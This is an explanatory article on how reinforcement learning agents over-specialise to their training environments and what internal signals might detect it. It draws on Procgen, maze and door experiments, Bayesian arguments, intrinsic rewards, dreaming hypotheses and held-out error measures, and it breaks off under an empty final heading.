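# Internal signals for detecting over-specialised models in learning agents

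## What it means for an agent's model to be too specific

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action in an environment such as a video game or a simulated room, observes the result, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. This works well if the agent later acts in the same environment it trained in. It can perform badly in a different one, because an agent can earn a high reward in training by relying on details that exist nowhere else. A model is over-specialised when it relies on features of the training environments that do not hold in the environments the agent will face.

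To detect by itself that its model is too specific, an agent would need a monitor, meaning an internal process that computes a signal about the model's quality or scope. Which signal would work depends on which of several quite different things has gone wrong.

### The parts of a learning agent

The agent's policy is the rule that takes what the agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The reward defines the goal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates the reward, which measures immediate performance, from the value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect to accumulate from a given state. For example, a mouse in a maze might earn nothing until it reaches the cheese. Every square without cheese has a reward of zero, but the square next to the cheese has a much higher value than a dead end on the far side.

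Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next given its situation and action. The agent can use it to predict the results of actions before taking them. Many successful agents learn a policy directly, without a world model. Both world models and policies can be over-specialised, so that in a new place the agent predicts the wrong thing or takes the wrong action.

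The task need not supply all of the reward. Many researchers add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself:

r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic

Here β sets the weight of the agent's own, intrinsic reward relative to the task's reward. When β is zero, the agent pursues only the task. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes intrinsic reward as derived from the agent's history and current model, and gives curiosity in animals as an example. An agent typically receives intrinsic reward for reaching a situation unlike those it has already been in, which is meant to help it see more of its environment and learn something broader from it.

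### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Testing an agent in the same environment it trained in can't show whether it has over-specialised, so researchers use families of environments. In the standard formal version, set out by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each member of the family is a context. The context stays fixed throughout an episode (one run from start to finish) but may change between episodes. In a video game, the context is the level. In a system that recommends medical treatment, each patient is a context, because patients react differently to the same drug. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses contexts that differ in physical properties such as gravity or friction, which is a natural choice for testing a world model.

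The agent trains on a sample of contexts. The experimenter then puts it into contexts it has never met and measures how well it does before any further training, which is zero-shot transfer. The difference is the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, unseen contexts)

where π is the policy and R is its expected return, the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over the contexts.

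A smaller gap between training and test performance does not always mean that an agent does better on new levels. A policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. An agent that scores 9 in training and 6 on new levels has a gap of 3, but it still does better on new levels than an agent that scores 5 on both. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at performance in the test contexts and using the gap as a supplement. They add that if one algorithm has a higher test score but a much larger gap, a cautious user may prefer the other algorithm in a new setting, because its performance there is less likely to differ greatly from its training performance.

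### Procgen

Much of the evidence on over-specialisation in reinforcement learning comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it at OpenAI to study this problem and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates the levels, so the supply is nearly endless. In CoinRun the player runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. In Heist it collects coloured keys to open locks. In Maze a mouse looks for a piece of cheese in a maze that ranges from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares at the hard setting. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. In every game the same action in the same state always has the same result.

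In the usual test, the agent trains on a fixed set of levels, 500 at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, and then plays levels from the full range. People still use this test. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 levels of each game and evaluates on later levels.

Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. Agents trained on small sets overfitted strongly in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels past a certain point also raised the *training* score, even though more levels should be harder to master. They attribute this to the mix of levels acting as a curriculum, in which an agent that has learned something general from some levels can use it on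 others.

The experimenters also ran a version in which the agent always played the levels in the same order, moving on only after finishing each one. Training scores improved steadily, and in most games the agents got through the first several levels competently. But when the experimenters shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### A maze with the walls hidden

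Agents generalise poorly in Maze even when they can see the walls. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents trained on 200 mazes with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, score 9.1 on those mazes and 5.6 on new ones. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the agents solve about 91% of the training mazes and 56% of the new ones. To find out what score is trivially achievable, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies that received no image. These policies score 5 in this version of Maze, so seeing the new mazes added only about 0.6 points.

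Zisselman and colleagues then hid the maze from the agent, which sees only its own position as a green dot. The walls, corridors and cheese are invisible, and the colours are the same in every level. The agent has to find walls by trying to move and seeing whether its position changes. They gave the policy a memory so that it could use the history of its own moves, and trained it on 128 mazes, where it reached 85% success. On new mazes it did about as well as a random policy, and over ten training runs its test performance never rose above its starting level.

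Zisselman and colleagues infer from the success rates that the policy learned to recognise which of the 128 familiar mazes it was in. On their account, the agent can identify the maze after a few moves and bumps and then follow a route it already knows, but this knowledge is useless in an unfamiliar maze. The success rates alone don't distinguish recognising the maze from some cruder kind of memorising, but either way the policy depended on something true only of those 128 mazes.

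What I find most useful in this experiment can be put impersonally: there was no misleading scenery in it.

 

The policy here over-specialised on the record of its own movements. When an image-based policy fails on a new level, the usually suspected cause is decoration, such as a background or a colour, but these levels had none. A general method was available. Procgen's mazes contain no loops, so an agent that follows one wall will eventually reach every corner of any maze. But a memorised route reaches the cheese sooner, and training favours early rewards.

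### Too much in the representation, or too little

An agent that acts on images usually works in two steps. An encoder turns the image into a shorter list of features, called the representation, and a decision part turns those features into an action. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) identifies which step causes the failure when an agent fails in a new environment.

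They measure regret, the best achievable return in an environment minus the return the agent obtains, on a scale where 1 is the worst. They take an agent trained in one environment, freeze its encoder, and retrain only the decision part in the test environment. The performance this recovers is decision regret, because the features held the necessary information and the agent used it badly. The remaining gap to an agent trained entirely in the test environment is recognition regret, because no decision rule could have made up for what the encoder left out.

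The experimenters tested this in small mazes where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. In training, the door was always red at the north end, green in the centre and blue at the south end. In the test, every door was grey. An agent that saw the unaltered image did almost perfectly in training but had a regret of 0.911 in the test. Of this, 0.647 was decision regret, though the split varied widely, with a spread of almost 0.4 on each part. The agent's representation was over-specific because it contained the door's colour, which doesn't matter, as well as its position, which does, so a grey door looked like a new situation. For another agent, the experimenters added false doors in the same colour as the real one, so that only the colour showed where to go. This agent's test regret was 0.837, mostly recognition regret. The experimenters call its representation under-specific because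 it lacked the door's position. A third agent, which saw every door as grey from the start, had no regret.

The term "under-specific" is misleading because it sounds like the opposite of over-specialised. Both failing agents were over-specialised, because each depended on door colours that held only in training.

Simplifying the representation doesn't reliably help either. When Hüyük and colleagues reduced the number of channels in the first agent's representation from 64, decision regret fell, as they had hoped. But the agent then relied on colour instead of position, so recognition regret rose and total regret did not improve.

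### Too specific for which future?

A second experiment by the same researchers, in the Atari game Pong, shows that no model is too specific in itself. They made the game fully deterministic, added a progress bar that counted the frames, and placed distracting images beside the playing field. Every game unfolded in the same way, so an agent could win by using the bar to time its moves, without looking at the ball. Four agents, which saw different parts of the screen, all learned to play with almost no regret in training. The researchers then tested them with new starting positions and, separately, with new distracting images.

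| What the agent saw | Regret with new starting positions | Regret with new distracting images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Playing field and distracting images | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Playing field only | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Frame counter only | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The agent that saw only the frame counter is about as narrow as an agent can be. It copes well with new distracting images, because it cannot see them, but fails badly when the ball's starting position changes. The agent that saw the field and the distracting images has the reverse problem. Whether either model is over-specialised therefore depends on which changes the agent will meet. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that, across such a broad class of problems, improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

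*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one number determines whether an agent has learned something too specific. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure if the robot reads it correctly. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo, it will sometimes misread the map. Relying on the map is still better if the robot reads more than 95% of new maps correctly. Below that, it should have learned to look through the windows, even though this was never the best strategy in any training zoo.

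An experiment supports this. An agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. When the trained agent is wrong, it keeps repeating the same guess. An agent that crosses off each failed guess and tries the next most likely label performs exactly as well in training and better on new pictures. The trained policy suits a world in which its first guess is always right, as it was for the training pictures.

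### Four different faults

A model can fit its training environments and fail later for at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An agent's model may be too specific because it has fitted noise. Suppose a lift breaks down at random one day in ten. An agent that has ridden it five times and seen it fail twice may learn that it fails 40% of the time, or that it fails on Tuesdays. More rides in the same lift will correct this. Procgen has little noise of this sort because its actions have deterministic effects.

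An agent's model may be too specific because the agent has visited too few states. An agent that finds a good route early tends to keep using it, so it gets little experience of states off that route. The agent then has to behave differently in the environments it already has, because more practice of the same kind adds nothing. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a result by Jiang and colleagues that agents which keep exploring throughout training can do better in test contexts, so narrow coverage probably accounts for some of the gap between training and test performance.

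Relying on a feature that happens to predict well in training is harder to correct. The red door was at the north end in every training maze, so however thoroughly an agent explored those mazes, its experience would only confirm the rule. The hidden maze is another example, because within the 128 training mazes, knowing which maze you are in is an excellent guide to where the cheese is. Only a context in which the feature fails can expose the problem. Sometimes more contexts from the same source are enough, as with the 10,000 levels in Procgen. For the coloured doors, no number of training mazes would have been enough, since the rule held in all of them.

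Finally, the environment may change after training ends, as when the zoo moves its otters or a robot's joints wear down. The model was right when the agent learned it, so no check during training could have found anything wrong. Only a signal that the agent computes after deployment could detect the change.

The generalisation gap is a single number, so it does not show which of these faults a model has. It may not reflect later change at all, because experimenters normally choose the test contexts before that change happens.

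### Two kinds of uncertainty

Several of the candidate signals try to measure how unsure the agent is, so the source of its uncertainty matters. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more data. Someone who has just moved to a town doesn't know whether the bakery opens on Sundays, but can find out by walking there one Sunday. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. After a thousand board games, the next roll of the die is as hard to predict as the first. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "epistemic" to the Greek word for knowledge and "aleatoric" to the Latin word for dice.

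A monitor for over-specialised models needs to track epistemic uncertainty. The zookeeper's doubt about an unfamiliar map is epistemic because training in more zoos would reduce it. The lift that fails at random one day in ten will keep surprising an agent even if its model of the lift is perfect, so an agent that took every surprise as a sign of a bad model would keep judging that model to be faulty.

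The line between chance and lack of knowledge is less firm than the definitions suggest. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, which would make the uncertainty a lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. In the hidden maze, an agent without memory cannot fully predict whether its next step will hit a wall, however many mazes it has practised in, whereas an agent with memory can know where a wall is after hitting it once.

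## Does an agent need a monitor of its own?

The case for giving an agent a monitor runs in five steps:

1. The agent will meet environments it did not train in.
2. An over-specialised model fails there.
3. The task reward the agent collects in training does not reveal the fault.
4. Some quantity that the agent can compute internally does reveal it.
5. Acting on that quantity reduces the failures.

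The first three claims are mostly true. The fourth is false if it means that an agent can find out from its training whether its model will work later. Whether the fifth is true depends on what the agent can do after the monitor raises an alarm.

### Failure that the reward does not show

An agent that only ever plays one level of one game doesn't need a monitor, and neither does a robot arm in a factory cell where nothing changes. Most agents face more variety than that. Ghosh and colleagues show that standard training can generalise poorly even when the new contexts come from the same source as the training ones, as new Procgen levels do.

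How much an over-specialised model lowers an agent's score depends partly on what the agent does after its first mistake. In the clothing experiment, Ghosh and colleagues ended each episode after 20 guesses, so an agent that keeps repeating a wrong first guess loses 20 points, while one that crosses off its failed guesses loses at most nine because there are only ten labels. Training can also leave an agent worse than no training would. When the same researchers trained PPO on only 50 mazes, its score on new mazes fell as training went on and ended below that of its initial random policy.

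The reward from levels an agent has already practised does not reveal this, as the two clothing agents earn the same reward in training. However, the reward an agent earns on its first attempt at a new level does measure how well it copes with unfamiliar situations. An agent that receives a steady supply of new levels could therefore learn something about its own generality from the task reward alone.

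### Two worlds with the same history

The claim that some internal quantity reveals the fault faces a much more serious objection. Suppose an agent trains in rooms with two doors, one red and one blue. In every training room, the red door is on the left and opens onto a reward, while the blue door is locked. The agent learns to go to the red door and never fails.

This could have happened in either of two worlds. In the colour world, red doors open wherever they are, while in the position world, the door on the left opens whatever its colour. Throughout training, the agent sees the same images, tries the same handles and collects the same rewards in both. Afterwards it enters rooms where the red door is on the right, and it always succeeds in the colour world and always fails in the position world.

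Everything the agent recorded in training is the same in both worlds, so a monitor that uses only this record gives the same output in both. If it raises the alarm, it is wrong in the colour world, where the model is fine. If it doesn't, it misses the fault in the position world. Making the monitor random doesn't help. If it raises the alarm with probability q, it gives a false alarm in the colour world with probability q and misses the fault in the position world with probability 1 − q. These two error rates always add up to 1, as they would if the monitor tossed a coin.

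This holds however sophisticated the monitor is. The agent's error on held-out training rooms, the speed at which its predictions improved, the state of its network's weights and the spread among several of its models all come from h, apart from random numbers unrelated to which world the agent is in.

Real training data often include a few rooms where colour and position don't coincide, and then the agent's history does contain the answer. But the coloured-door mazes of Hüyük and colleagues had no such rooms in training, and they are not bizarre mazes. When exceptions are missing from its history, an agent can't tell from that history whether they are missing from the world or only from its training.

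A signal can still show that several models fit equally well. An agent that keeps both rules, "red opens" and "left opens", can work out during training that both have been right every time and that they lead to different doors when red is on the right. The agent can then flag such a room as uncertain, though it can't yet tell which rule is right. When it gets there, it can try one door and, if that one is locked, try the other.

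Even this modest version requires the agent to have both rules, and training a single network normally produces only one. If an agent has five models that all rely on colour, they will agree perfectly in the new room even though they are all wrong.

### What an ideal agent would do

The two-worlds argument has a simple form in probability theory. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each way the world might be, and updates it on the evidence to get a posterior. For the two worlds:

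P(colour | h) / P(position | h) = [P(colour) / P(position)] × [P(h | colour) / P(h | position)]

The training history is equally probable in both worlds, so the last fraction is 1 and the agent finishes training with the same odds it started with. If colour was three times as likely to matter as position under its initial odds, it still is after training.

Ghosh and colleagues build their account of generalisation on a posterior of this kind. An environment is usually described as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's present observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. If something relevant is hidden, it is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. A maze in full view is an ordinary Markov decision process, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent with limited training is in much the same position as one that can't see everything, because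 it doesn't know which of several possible environments it is in. They call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP.

It works like this. The agent has seen training evidence D and has a posterior over the environments that could have produced it. At the start of each episode, one environment M is drawn from that posterior. It stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent can observe its own situation in M but not which M it is. The agent's task is to choose a policy that earns the most on average over many such episodes. Their Proposition 5.1 is that a policy's average return in this imaginary problem equals its expected return when it is tested for real:

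J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

Here J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. The proof is short because both sides are averages over the same posterior. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best policy for generalising from D.

An agent that followed this policy would not need a separate alarm, because its uncertainty about the doors would already affect how it chose between them. In the clothing task, the ideal agent crosses off its failed guesses. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that in a maze it might act decisively where the maze resembles those it has trained in and move at random where it is less sure. You could call the posterior a monitor, since it contains information about the limits of the agent's knowledge, but no separate component has to compare it with a threshold and raise a warning.

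The ideal agent also considers how much is at stake, which a simple confidence signal would leave out. Suppose, in an example adapted from the same paper, that an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the environments the agent might be in and loses 200 points per step in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns zero. The action is the best choice in almost every possible environment, but it loses 1.01 points per step on average. An agent that chooses at random between acting and doing nothing loses only half as much. An alarm set to go off when the agent is less than 95% sure which action is best would never go off here, because the agent is 99% sure.

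Proposition 5.1 assumes that the prior is right, meaning that the true environment is drawn from the distribution the agent started with. This is a strong assumption. In the two-door world, training doesn't change the odds, so the agent's success depends entirely on its prior. If that prior gives the position world zero probability, the agent will go to the red door with complete confidence and find it locked.

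### When switching pays: the zookeeper again

Suppose the robot zookeeper has several map-reading models. It follows the map only when they agree, and otherwise peeks through the windows, with its 95% success rate. If they agree in a share p of new zoos, and are right in a share a of those, then:

success = p·a + (1 − p)·0.95

For example, if the models agree in 80% of new zoos and are right 99% of the time when they do, the robot finds the otters in 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 98.2% of zoos, compared with 95% if it peeks everywhere. But if the models are right only 90% of the time when they agree, it finds them in 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 91% of zoos, and would do better to ignore the map.

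The difference between switching and always peeking is p × (a − 0.95), where p is how often the models agree and a is how often they are right when they agree. The monitor therefore helps only if a is above 0.95, the accuracy of peeking. The value of p affects only the size of the gain or loss. If the models have all made the same mistake, they will agree with one another, and the robot will trust the map in exactly the zoos where it shouldn't.

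The zookeeper is also lucky to have a fallback. Peeking takes longer to think of than reading a map, but it works nearly everywhere. If an agent has no fallback and can't stop or ask for help, even a perfectly accurate alarm won't change what it does.

### Agents with limits

No real agent can hold a posterior over every environment it might meet. The best argument for a separate monitor is that it may make up for what the agent can't compute. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) make a similar argument for intrinsic rewards in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They distinguish the designer's goal from the agent's reward, and argue that a limited agent can serve the designer's goal better if its reward differs somewhat from that goal.

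In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a small grid. A worm appears in one of the two right-hand corners, and when the bird eats it, another appears in the other corner. The shortest path between them passes through a dark room two squares in size, where the bird can't tell which square it is on. The bird learns a world model by counting what follows each action, but the model predicts what comes next from only the current observation and action. That isn't enough in the dark room, because where the bird comes out depends on where it went in.

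Rewarded only for worms, the bird kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, since its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other. It earned 0.0138 worms per step, or about one every 72 steps. Sorg and colleagues then gave it an internal reward made up of three parts:

r = 0.267 × (worm eaten) − 0.963 × (recent model error) + 0.047 × (unfamiliarity)

The bird now avoided the dark room and walked the long way round. It earned 0.0895 worms per step (about one every 11 steps), nearly matching the 0.0903 earned by the best agent that stays out of the room.

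The error term is a monitor in the sense used here, and like many such signals it has to deal with randomness. Moves in this world fail at random one time in ten, so even a perfect model makes errors. To separate these random failures from faults in the model, Sorg and colleagues average the errors with their signs before squaring them. If the model gives a move a 90% chance of success, the error is +0.1 when the move succeeds and −0.9 when it fails, so nine successes and one failure add up to zero. In the dark room, the errors can run in one direction for several steps, so they don't cancel.

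The bird gets a small reward for unfamiliarity because every model is bad at first. Without that reward, a bird that dislikes its own errors might never stay in a new place long enough to learn.

This experiment is limited evidence. Sorg and colleagues chose the three weights by searching for those that worked best in this environment, though the same weights also did well in a second one, where a fan blew the bird away from its food (0.0782 worms per step, against 0.0335 for the bird rewarded only for worms). More importantly, the bird's monitor measured errors that had happened in places the bird was already visiting, so it would have no errors to average for an agent with a perfect record in the two-door rooms.

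Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that internal rewards stop helping as an agent's limits disappear. In another of their experiments, which limited how far ahead the agent could plan, the benefit vanished once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, as far as the task required. This fits well with Ghosh and colleagues' result, in that an ideal agent doesn't need the monitor that helps a limited one.

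### Would a rational agent get bored?

An intelligent agent does not necessarily need a drive away from the familiar, such as boredom. Consider an agent whose only goal is to deliver parcels quickly. It should look for better routes as long as it expects the search to save more time than it takes. It will search a lot early on, then less as there is less left to find, and eventually it may drive the same route every day for ever. It loses nothing by this, because more searching would no longer save time overall. People enjoy novelty for its own sake, which leads them to explore, but an agent could do all the worthwhile exploring without that desire.

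I.e. exploration can be the result of a calculation.

The weakness of this calculation is that it relies on the agent's own model. Suppose the parcel agent tried two side streets in its first week and both were dead ends. Its model may now predict that side streets never lead anywhere, so the agent expects to gain nothing from trying a third, even if the third is a shortcut. An ideal agent would have stayed uncertain about side streets, but a limited one may not have. A crude drive to try whatever it hasn't tried lately could then lead it to the shortcut.

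A boredom drive needs a sensible measure of what counts as new. If a slightly different shade of pixel is enough, an agent could play one level of a game forever without getting bored. In the two-door rooms, the agent would learn nothing from boredom, because the blue door on the right would be locked in both worlds, however often the agent tried it.

### Remedies that need no detector

A designer can also skip detection and try to prevent over-specialisation. One way is to train the agent in many more contexts, as with the 10,000 Procgen levels. Another is regularisation, meaning any method that makes it harder for a network to fit the details of its training data. Dropout, for example, removes a random part of the network's input or internal activity during training. In domain randomisation, the designer randomly varies features such as textures or friction during training.

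Domain randomisation would work very well in the position world. If the designer repaints the doors at random, colour stops predicting anything and the agent learns to go left. In the colour world, the same repainting would destroy the only useful clue. The designer has to know which features don't matter, because the training rooms don't provide that evidence.

More general kinds of noise have a different weakness. A common kind is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods like this can do arbitrarily worse than the ideal policy because they ignore what the agent is uncertain about. The ideal maze agent acts decisively in some mazes and erratically in others, but an entropy bonus pushes an agent towards randomness in all of them. In their Procgen comparison, their own method, LEEP, which trains several linked policies, did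 better than PPO agents with an entropy bonus in three of the four games.

### Dreaming as a routine remedy

Dreams may be a remedy of this sort in animals. Hoel (2020), in *The Overfitted Brain*, proposes that they evolved to stop the brain from fitting its daily experience too closely. An animal's days are repetitive and cover only a small part of what it could encounter. Mammals also can't switch off learning from them, Hoel writes in Nautilus' *Weird Dreams Train Our Brains to Be Better Learners*. On his account, random activity high up in the brain produces distorted experiences at night, and learning from these makes the brain fit the details of the day less closely.

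Hoel compares three features of dreams with methods from machine learning. Dreams contain less detail than waking life, as if part of the input had dropped out. They are strange, like the inputs in domain randomisation. They also have a story, because the brain generates them from its own model and people understand the world through events. An animal that blanked out part of its vision while hunting would be in danger, so this kind of training has to wait until it is asleep. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012) anticipated this idea by suggesting that varied dreams keep the brain's model from overfitting to a narrow range of experience.

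Some of the evidence Hoel cites is suggestive. The surest way to make people dream about something is to have them do it repeatedly, as experimenters have done with Tetris, and the dreams are loose variations on the game. In another study, too much practice at telling visual textures apart made people worse at that same task, and sleep restored their performance. This doesn't quite match overfitting, because an overfitted network does well on the material it has practised and badly on new material.

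A better test is whether sleep helps people apply what they have learned to something new, but results on this conflict. *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning* (2025) reports a benefit specific to sleep. After 12 waking hours, 150 people who had picked up a visual pattern without realising it scored 51.8% on new material with the same structure, no better than guessing.

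Talamini, van Moorselaar and colleagues (2022) found no such benefit in *No evidence for a preferential role of sleep in episodic memory abstraction*. In one of their two experiments, people learned where 72 faces belonged on a screen. For half of the faces, the location followed from a combination of features such as age and headwear. Twelve hours later, the experimenters tested whether people could place new faces by the same rules. In the other experiment, the interval was 60 hours and some participants went without sleep on the first night. In both, people generalised equally well whether or not they had slept. Sleep did help them remember the details of what they had learned. These results count against Hoel's view that sleep matters more for generalising than for memorising.

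*Examining the effects of time of day and sleep on generalization* (2021) also reports no difference between 12 hours with sleep and 12 hours awake. This is weaker evidence, because neither group did better than chance in the later test, so there was little for sleep to improve.

None of these experiments separates the effects of dreaming from those of the rest of sleep. *Mechanisms contributing to sleep-dependent memory generalization* (Lerner, Pilly and Moustafa, 2022) attributes sleep's role in generalisation mainly to the non-REM stages, while vivid dreams are most common in REM sleep. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) reports that N2, also a non-REM stage, made a sudden insight more likely among 90 people who took a 20-minute nap. Hoel can answer that people dream in every stage of sleep, but then comparing the stages can't test his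 hypothesis.

Computer simulations show that something like dreaming can help a network. In *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2022) trained a model of the visual system on photographs and house numbers, alternating between a waking phase and two kinds of sleep. In the REM-like phase, the network combined old memories into new images and learned to make them look real. Without this phase, its representations were less useful for identifying what an image showed. In the non-REM-like phase, it replayed single memories with patches missing. Without that phase, it performed less well on partly hidden objects. This is an awkward fit with Hoel's account, because the corrupted input comes in the phase modelled on non-REM sleep, while the network is trained to produce realistic images in the REM-like phase.

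Researchers also disagree about how strange dreams are. *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams* (2022) describes several rival theories on which dreams are fairly realistic and continuous with waking life. If these theories are right, the comparison with domain randomisation is weaker, though a realistic dream can still contain events that never happened. The hypothesis remains a proposal, and *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* (2026) describes it as one.

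Hoel's remedy may also rely partly on a detector. He suggests that the parts of the brain an animal has used most during the day become overfitted and are then most likely to trigger dreams. The brain would in effect be tracking how much it had used each skill. But heavy use is a poor guide to over-specialisation. A taxi driver who crosses a different part of the city every day uses the same skills as heavily as a bus driver who repeats one route, but needs the remedy much less.

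## Signals available during training: held-back experience and the state of the network

An agent's error on its training data can't show overfitting, because memorising the data lowers that error too. An agent that has memorised which of its five rides in the unreliable lift failed makes no mistakes about those five, but can't predict the sixth any better than before.

In supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, the usual way to limit over-specialisation is early stopping. The experimenter keeps some examples out of training and periodically tests the network on them. At first the error falls on both the training examples and the held-back ones. When it starts to rise on the held-back examples while still falling on the training examples, the network is probably fitting details specific to its training set, and the experimenter stops training.

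A learning agent can't stop training its world model when the model overfits, because its data keep changing. An agent that stopped after overfitting its first room would have no model of the second. *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio* (Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard, 2023) points out that the agent also derives its policy from the model, and that the policy determines which data it collects next. A bad early fit can therefore lead to worse data later.

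### Adjusting how much the world model trains

Dorka and colleagues keep the held-back data but change what the agent does with the result. Most agents of this kind have a fixed update-to-data ratio, which is the number of training updates they make per step in the environment. Too few updates leave the world model inaccurate, and too many make it overfit. The new method adjusts the ratio during training:

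1. Now and then, the agent stores a few episodes separately and never trains on them.
2. At regular intervals, it measures the world model's error on this held-back experience.
3. If the error has fallen since the last check, the agent trains more per step. If not, it trains less.

With u for the ratio and L for the held-back error, the rule is:

u_new = u × c, if L_now < L_previous
u_new = u / c, if L_now ≥ L_previous

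In the experiments, c was 1.3 and the agent checked its error every 500 steps. An agent that starts with one update every 16 steps and sees its error fall three times in a row will then make one about every seven steps. (A fall in prediction error is also called learning progress when an agent uses it to decide where to explore.)

The researchers tested this on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. They measured how well the model reconstructed held-back images. On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play in each (about two hours), the average score over the middle half of the runs was roughly 300% higher than with the standard setting of one update every 16 steps.

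Most of that gain probably came from training more. The adjusted agents averaged one update every 3.91 steps, and agents with a fixed rate of one every two or four steps did about as well. One update per step was worse than one every two, so more training eventually hurt performance. The monitor's main benefit in Atari was finding a good rate in a single run, without a search through six settings.

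The results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks with simulated bodies, are better evidence for the monitor itself. The adjusted agents updated once every 5.84 steps on average, slightly less often than the standard every five, and still did significantly better overall. They also coped better with a learning rate set about three times too high or too low.

The rule can make the agent train less when it should train more. When the agent adds held-back data from a part of the environment it has only just discovered, the error may rise because the data are unfamiliar, and the rule then reduces training. This problem probably mattered little in the experiments, because the agent added held-back data only once every 100,000 steps and checked its error 200 times in between.

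### Temporal-difference error on held-back data

An agent without a world model doesn't predict observations, so it needs a different error to measure. Many such agents learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward they will collect if they take action a in state s and follow their policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the gap between this estimate and a slightly better-informed one made a step later:

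TD error = r + γ·Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent's policy chooses there, and γ discounts later rewards. Q̄ is a delayed copy of Q, which keeps the target from moving too quickly. For example, a mouse might value a step towards the cheese at 6, take it, earn nothing, and value its next step at 9. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1, and the squared error is 4.41. Training reduces the average squared error.

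In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023), Li, Kumar and colleagues used this error to investigate why SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated bodies, often does worse when it makes more updates per step. They focused mainly on a simulated fish learning to swim, where the problem was largest.

First they tested other explanations for why extra updates hurt SAC. They gave it the recorded experience of a more successful agent to rule out its own poor exploration, then shuffled the recording to rule out changes in the character of the data during training. Extra updates still hurt in both cases. SAC might also have been overrating actions that were missing from the data, but in the fish task this overrating stayed much the same while performance fell.

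They then used several measures to choose among 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step. In the fish task, choosing the setting with the lowest TD error on held-back data gave an average rank of 1.36, where 1 is the best of the four settings and 4 the worst. Choosing by TD error on the training data gave 2.44, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from picking at random. But over seven tasks the average rank was 1.61 with held-back data and 1.70 with training data, each with a standard error of about 0.05, so the advantage of held-back data was much smaller outside the fish task.

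Li and colleagues based a method called AVTD on this. It trains several agents side by side, each with a different form of regularisation, and lets the one with the lowest held-back TD error act. All the agents learn from the same pool of experience, because with separate pools the method would tend to choose the agent that had learned least. For example, a mouse that has never found the cheese can value every square at zero, and its TD error will then be zero everywhere it has been.

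Across 13 tasks, AVTD had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best fixed choice of regularisation. It failed on one task, swinging a jointed pendulum upright, where it settled on a poor choice.

The researchers say that held-back TD error indicates when extra updates will fail but can't establish that overfitting is the reason. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* instead attributes the failure to Q-values that become far too large, even for actions the agent has data on, and reports that a simple normalisation lets agents learn with many updates per step.

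### What held-back experience misses

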